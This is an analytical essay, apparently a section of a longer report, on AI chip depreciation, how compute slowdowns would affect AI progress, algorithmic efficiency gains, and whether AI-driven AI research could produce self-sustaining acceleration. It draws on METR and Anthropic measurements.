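When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, a charge called *depreciation*. A longer assumed life means a smaller charge each year and a higher reported profit. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the large cloud companies commonly used to assume three or four years and now assume five or six. In early 2025 Amazon went back from six years to five for some of its equipment, citing the pace of AI development. Around the same time, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, which added $2.6 billion to its 2025 earnings of $60.5 billion, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*.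 Neoclouds also use different estimates. CoreWeave assumes six years and its competitor Nebius four, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*.

The investor Michael Burry calls the longer lives a form of fraud. He estimates that the industry will understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper is not persuaded, because companies have different plans for the same equipment, and one that sells its chips after three years gets part of the cost back. A company whose estimate is too long also soon has to take a charge, as Amazon did when it retired equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million. These points answer the accusation of fraud well, but they don't show how long a chip can earn money.

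AI chips might become unprofitable sooner than their owners expect, as bitcoin mining machines seem to have done. DSHR's Blog (2025) cites an estimate that mining machines stayed profitable for only 16 months, although their owners spread the cost over five years. But mining machines all do the same calculation and compete for a fixed supply of new coins, so efficient machines quickly make older ones unprofitable. AI work is more varied, and SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* argues that chips can train new models at first, run finished ones in their third and fourth years, and do routine work in their fifth.

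Resale prices show how much value chips lose. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for two Nvidia chips. The V100 cost $10,000 when it came out in 2018. Six years later the researchers bought some for $215 each, or 2 per cent of the original price, and by March 2026 they cost $60. The A100 cost $12,000 when it came out in 2020. In March 2026, when it was nearly as old as the V100s had been when the researchers bought them, it sold for $1,900, or 16 per cent of its original price. The difference may be partly because the researchers bought the V100s in bulk and partly because AI chips were in short supply in 2026.

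Even a $60 chip can be useful. Cao and colleagues connected 128 V100s and ran language models on them for a year. Copying their system would cost about $22,000, compared with $600,000 for a system with eight of Nvidia's much newer B200 chips. For each dollar of hardware, the old chips produced about 35 times as many tokens a second with a small model and three times as many with a larger one. But they use far more electricity per token, so they save money only where electricity is cheap. Old fibre is easier to reuse because it has no such disadvantage.

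Rental prices suggest much longer lives. The price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) puts the chip's rental price at $3.28 in September, 22 per cent more than a month earlier. That month the newer B200 was worth 158 per cent of its launch price, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200*.

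The size of the increase is uncertain. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents rose 35 per cent between January and October, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54 per cent. Both cite the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used figures from the data company Ornn. The second report also says that H100 rents fell about 23 per cent in the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis's contract prices were rising. SemiAnalysis arranges rentals and Ornn sells price data, so both have an interest in the market.

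These 2026 rents are poor evidence of how long chips would stay profitable after a crash, because they all come from a shortage. SemiAnalysis points out that higher rents keep a chip profitable for longer. By the same reasoning, a glut would make it unprofitable sooner. If new chips do 40 per cent more work per unit of electricity each year, as Alderson estimates, a five-year-old chip needs more than five times as much electricity as a new one for the same job. Its owner can afford that electricity when the chip rents for $3 an hour, but perhaps not after a price war.

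### How far progress has depended on spending

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. METR's time horizons grew exponentially over the same period. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model that connects the two.

In their model, a time horizon depends on the computing power used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power. A slowdown in computing power therefore reduces progress twice, first by limiting training and then by limiting experiments. They conclude that

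future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future growth of computing power / past growth of computing power),

where growth means the number of doublings a year. If computing power doubles half as often, so does the time horizon.

The next table applies this to a time horizon that doubles every seven months while computing power grows 4.5-fold a year. The third row assumes that spending stops growing but each dollar buys 40 per cent more computing power every year.

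| Yearly growth of computing power | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 7 months |
| 2.1-fold | 14 months |
| 1.4-fold | about 31 months |
| None | No steady doubling |

In the last row, models still improve as researchers find better algorithms, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Whitfill and colleagues also applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date when models complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. Both dates may be too late, because by the autumn of 2026 the best models had already reached tasks of about a working week. The proportional relation could still hold even if the starting point was wrong.

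The evidence for that relation is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which includes several sizes trained by much the same methods. Within each family, the time horizon rose fairly regularly with training but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If that levelling-off is real, a slowdown in spending would do more harm than the table suggests. The number of researchers also grew with computing power. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, halving the growth of computing power cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

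### What a slump would do to training and use

A slump in investment does not remove the data centres that already exist. It doesn't necessarily stop their number from growing either. After 2000, American investment in technology fell by 18.6 per cent over two years, and after two booms in the 1960s it fell by 5 per cent, according to Klement, in *What if the AI boom goes into reverse?*

From 2024 to 2026 the four hyperscalers will have invested about $1.38 trillion. If they cut their yearly capex by 18.6 per cent in 2027, they would still spend $594 billion that year and add 43 per cent to the three-year total. Equipment makers did much worse after 2000 than technology as a whole. If capex fell as steeply as revenue did at Ciena, one of those equipment makers, the hyperscalers would spend about $140 billion in 2027 and add only 10 per cent. These percentages measure spending, and computing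 power would grow somewhat faster because chips would be better.

AI developers that depend on outside investors would have to cut spending sooner. Experiments would be easiest to cut, because customers do not depend on them. Whitfill and colleagues assume that final training runs use only about a tenth of the computing power that goes into research and development. A developer could therefore finish its next model on schedule while cutting the experiments that would have improved the one after it. People outside the company might not notice the slowdown for a year or more.

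People could go on using existing models after a crash. Bankrupt neoclouds, or whoever bought their chips, would probably rent the chips out cheaply, and nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. Use of AI might keep growing, as internet traffic did through the dot-com crash, at least until the chips needed replacing.

AI progress is less protected from a crash than the internet's growth was. By 2002, carriers had laid the long-distance cables that internet users needed, so traffic could grow without new ones. A better AI model needs a new training run, and so far the best models have usually needed larger runs.

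Some developers might still gain from a crash. If half of them failed and the others bought their chips, the survivors would have twice as much computing power without anyone making a new chip. That could be enough for one or two larger training runs, but the survivors could not double their computing power this way every year.

### Could better algorithms make up the difference?

The philosopher Toby Ord is among those who expect progress to slow when developers can no longer multiply their spending. They could reach that limit without a crash. The hyperscalers' capex has almost tripled in two years. If it tripled again by 2028 and once more by 2030, it would exceed $6 trillion a year, about four times Klement's figure for all annual investment in technology equipment and software. On this view, a crash would only bring forward an unavoidable slowdown.

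Others expect better algorithms to sustain progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about fivefold a year, with a range from twofold to tenfold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold. Their figures imply that if this rate continued while the computing power used for training stayed level, time horizons would double about every 14 months, half as fast as the seven-month trend.

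Algorithmic progress might not continue after a crash, because it may depend on ever larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

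Much of the rest came from the *transformer*, the design behind today's chatbots, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of accuracy and only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level, so its advantage grew with the amount of training. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both bring larger gains at larger scale.

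This is a good reason not to treat better algorithms as a separate source of progress that would survive a slump unchanged. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and the 88 per cent figure is an extrapolation from these to commercial models, which are far larger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not test the question in detail for lack of data.

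The findings also concern past discoveries. Developers would keep the efficiency gains they had already made at today's scale, and researchers short of computing power would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more. They might find another improvement as large as the transformer, though nobody can say when. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that computing power, not labour, limits the search, which may no longer be true if AI systems do much of the research.

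## Whether AI that improves AI breaks the pattern

The strongest objection to all three comparisons is that AI models now do part of the research that leads to better AI models. Faster aircraft, and the equipment that multiplied the capacity of fibre-optic cables, were designed by human engineers. If AI speeds up its own improvement, the pace of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to how capable it will become, how soon firms will want it and what its data centres will earn.

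*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and predicted an "intelligence explosion". METR (2026) notes that people now use "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. Some apply it to any contribution by AI to AI research, while others reserve it for full automation of that research or for growth faster than exponential. AI already contributes to AI research, so a forecaster needs to know how strong the feedback is.

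### Computers and the internet as partial precedents

Engineers have used computers to design chips since the 1970s, so each generation of chips gave them faster machines for designing the next. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, without speeding up. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of chips required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Those researchers had far better computers than their predecessors, so better computers did not make up for the growing difficulty.

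Chips are not unusual in this respect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the same research as evidence that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

The internet, like printing before it, helped research by letting people share results. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that more people can then work in parallel and fewer repeat what others have done. Progress can therefore accelerate even while each gain takes more work. But Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity across the economy kept falling while the internet spread.

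These precedents are only partial, because people still decided what to try next. AI might take over that part of research as well.

### When growth speeds up, holds steady or fades

Suppose an AI company doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, so that a given level of ability takes half as much computing power, and then tries to double it again. A simplified version of the model that Cunningham and colleagues use is

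time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d / m,

where d is the factor by which the research needed grows from one doubling to the next, and m is the factor by which research effort grows. Effort can grow because the company hires people and buys chips, or because better AI does more of the work. The table assumes that the company does not hire anyone or buy any chips, so m depends on AI alone. Each doubling needs twice as much research as the last (d = 2).

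| Growth in effort per doubling (m) | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from AI) | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | Fades quickly |
| 1.5 | 12 | 16 | 21 | 28 | 38 | Fades slowly |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Holds steady |
| 2.5 | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 | Speeds up |

Growth speeds up by itself only if m is greater than d. In the last row, the doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. Cunningham and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion. Stine's curve for the speed of vehicles became vertical in the same way. The row's figures apply only if m and d stay constant, which is not guaranteed.

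Bloom and colleagues' figures give a rough value of d for chips. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over about 20 doublings, so each doubling took about 15 per cent more researchers than the last. In AI, d has been much higher. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled every year, so each doubling of efficiency took about twice as much effort as the one before. AI companies may have expanded so fast that their researchers often duplicated one another's work, which would make d look higher than it is. Still, on these estimates, algorithms improved exponentially only because companies kept multiplying their research effort.

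### What AI contributes to AI research

Most figures on AI's contribution come from the companies themselves.

| Measure | Value | Date (2026) | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% | August | Anthropic |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, compared with 2024 | about 8 times | Second quarter | Anthropic |
| Productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 times | April | Anthropic's staff, about themselves |
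| Productivity with the best internal model | about 12 times | October | Anthropic's staff, about themselves |
| Spending on AI by the median OpenAI researcher | about $600 a day | August | OpenAI |
| Speed of improvement in Anthropic's models, compared with the period before October 2025 | 1.9 times | October | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The 26 per cent comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, "leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share was under 1 per cent in February. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

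However, the share of the work that Claude leads does not measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude leads the tasks that were easiest to hand over, and those tasks were not holding up research, progress may hardly accelerate. Similarly, METR (2026) calculated that an eightfold rise in code would make researchers only about √8 = 2.8 times as productive if they used to spend half their time coding. If AI mostly speeds up the less important code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Even that may be too high, because AI might simply write longer programs.

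Anthropic's estimates of the overall speed-up have stayed below a factor of two. Its public risk report of August described a substantial gain in research speed, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the unpublished version was less certain. The central estimate in that version was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a value above two plausible. Later system cards, the documents that accompany new models, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and 1.7 for Haiku 5.5.

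METR, which also read the unpublished version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most independent estimate of the speed-up, concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. The 1.9 in the table is based on benchmark scores and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The 1.9 is higher than the figure for Haiku 5.5 because METR included models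 that Anthropic had not released.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but Infobae reports that this figure is very uncertain. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR treats the staff's claim of a 12-fold gain as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

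Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, chose which evidence METR could publish. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to determine exactly how much AI speeds up research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promises that the company will publish its own analysis.

Much of the data from OpenAI concerns how much AI its researchers use. The daily spending in the table rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June. Willison (2026) guesses that it rose steeply after July because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of research computing power going to its internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. This growth in use shows that researchers find the agents useful, but if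 it produces only a modest acceleration, each additional agent must be adding little.

Ramez Naam's reading of OpenAI's data supports the same conclusion. He finds that the agents are still reliable only on very short research tasks, so researchers still have to divide up the work and check the results. But Naam measures what agents can do alone, and METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly as an assistant. That help could still speed up research a lot, even if progress towards autonomy is slow.

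### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, progress would accelerate without more people or chips if each extra point raised research effort by about 15 per cent. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so at that rate it would also roughly double research effort, and m would equal d.

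They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, equivalent to 9 per cent a point compounded over 16 points. That makes m about 1.5, as in the second row of the table above, where growth fades slowly.

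Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because the engineers may have overestimated their gains and research also needs computing power. If staff account for a third of the cost, as in one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, quadrupling their productivity multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or 3 per cent a point.

The figure may be rising, though. In polls, Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold gain in April and a 12-fold gain in October. If their answers are accurate, that threefold increase exceeds 15 per cent a point unless the models gained about eight points or more in those six months. The polls are too weak to show that the loop has passed the threshold, but they are a reason not to assume that an estimate from September still holds.

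A loop that can't sustain itself can still greatly speed up progress. Effort has to double for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency. If that increase comes only from people and chips, and their combined contribution triples every year, a doubling takes 7.6 months. If AI multiplies effort by 1.5 over each doubling, people and chips have to multiply it by only 1.33, which takes 3.1 months. Algorithms then improve 2.4 times as fast. Ability improves only about 1.6 times as fast, because it also depends on training compute, which grows at the same rate as before.

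The twofold acceleration that METR found is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade if companies stopped hiring and buying chips. In such a loop, the speed-up eventually settles at a constant multiple, whereas above the threshold it keeps growing. One year of data is too little to tell the two apart or to support thezvi's "naive extrapolation", in which AI might fully automate its own research in less than a year. METR's assessment also doesn't independently confirm the model, because the model's lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR.

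### Experiments, chips and power still take time

AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may still run for days. If waiting for results takes half of a project's time, even an infinitely fast AI researcher can make the project only twice as fast. Checking the work can also limit the speedup. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

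More AI researchers may not help much if they all have to wait for the same result. Ten thousand agents can test ten thousand ideas at once, but they can't start an experiment that depends on the current one's result until the current one finishes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Phil Trammell on this limit, which he thinks could delay an explosion even after AI has automated research.

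AI may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but mostly takes the low-hanging ones. Progress is fast until those are gone. Some of the possible gains are also limited. If a program uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, research can at most double the program's efficiency.

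The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives some evidence about progress after the easy gains have gone. Its participants have made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions. But METR started its agents from a program that people had already optimised heavily, so the test shows how they do at this late stage and may understate their value in newer areas of research.

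Better algorithms may also be of little use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithm improves a model only if the developer has enough training compute to exploit it. If computing power stopped growing, models' abilities would then level off however good the algorithms became. They also suggest a more optimistic explanation for the apparent link between algorithms and scale: researchers may have looked for methods that suit ever larger training runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and might find other methods if chips were scarce.

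Nobody has measured how well AI researchers can replace experiments. A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite tried to estimate this from changes in the prices of labour and computing power, but its results were inconclusive. METR's assessment shows that progress can accelerate without faster growth in training compute. But training compute kept growing, so the finding does not show what would happen if that growth stopped.

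Chips and power stations take years to build, and other people can delay them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI that designs better algorithms can't approve a building or connect it to the grid. But it may need less new hardware if its algorithms make better use of existing chips.

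### What the loop would change in each comparison

If the loop stays below the threshold, AI could still level off as aircraft speed did, but it would get further first than it would without AI's help. Suppose algorithms are doubling in efficiency every three months with that help, and companies then stop adding researchers and chips. With m at 1.5, efficiency would double six or seven times in the next five years, with each doubling taking a third longer than the last. Without AI's help, progress would have been slower to begin with, and efficiency would double fewer than three times in those five years.

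Aviation would be a poor guide for as long as the loop stayed above the threshold. Airliners stopped getting faster because each gain cost more than buyers would pay. With a strong loop, each gain would take less human effort. Progress could still reach a ceiling later, or governments could halt it, as the American government halted supersonic flight over land. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three scenarios, including one in which the trend turns out to be an S-curve. The company considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, but an S-curve also flattens very little in its early stages.

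Whether the internet remains a useful guide to AI adoption depends on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI that improves AI could greatly increase the narrow abilities while models remained unreliable at office work, and the internet would then still be a reasonable guide. If the gains also made AI reliable enough to take over whole jobs, firms would have less to reorganise before using it. Even then, court cases and the approval of medicines would not speed up by as much as research did.

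If the loop in which AI improves AI is weak, progress will continue to depend on buying more chips. Data-centre owners could keep those chips busy with AI research and still not earn enough to repay their loans.

A strong loop could make the investment profitable by producing models worth far more to customers. It could also create a glut, as WDM did in fibre, if better algorithms raised the capacity of existing chips faster than use grew. Either way, one developer might get far enough ahead to take most of the customers, while its competitors still owed rent on their chips.
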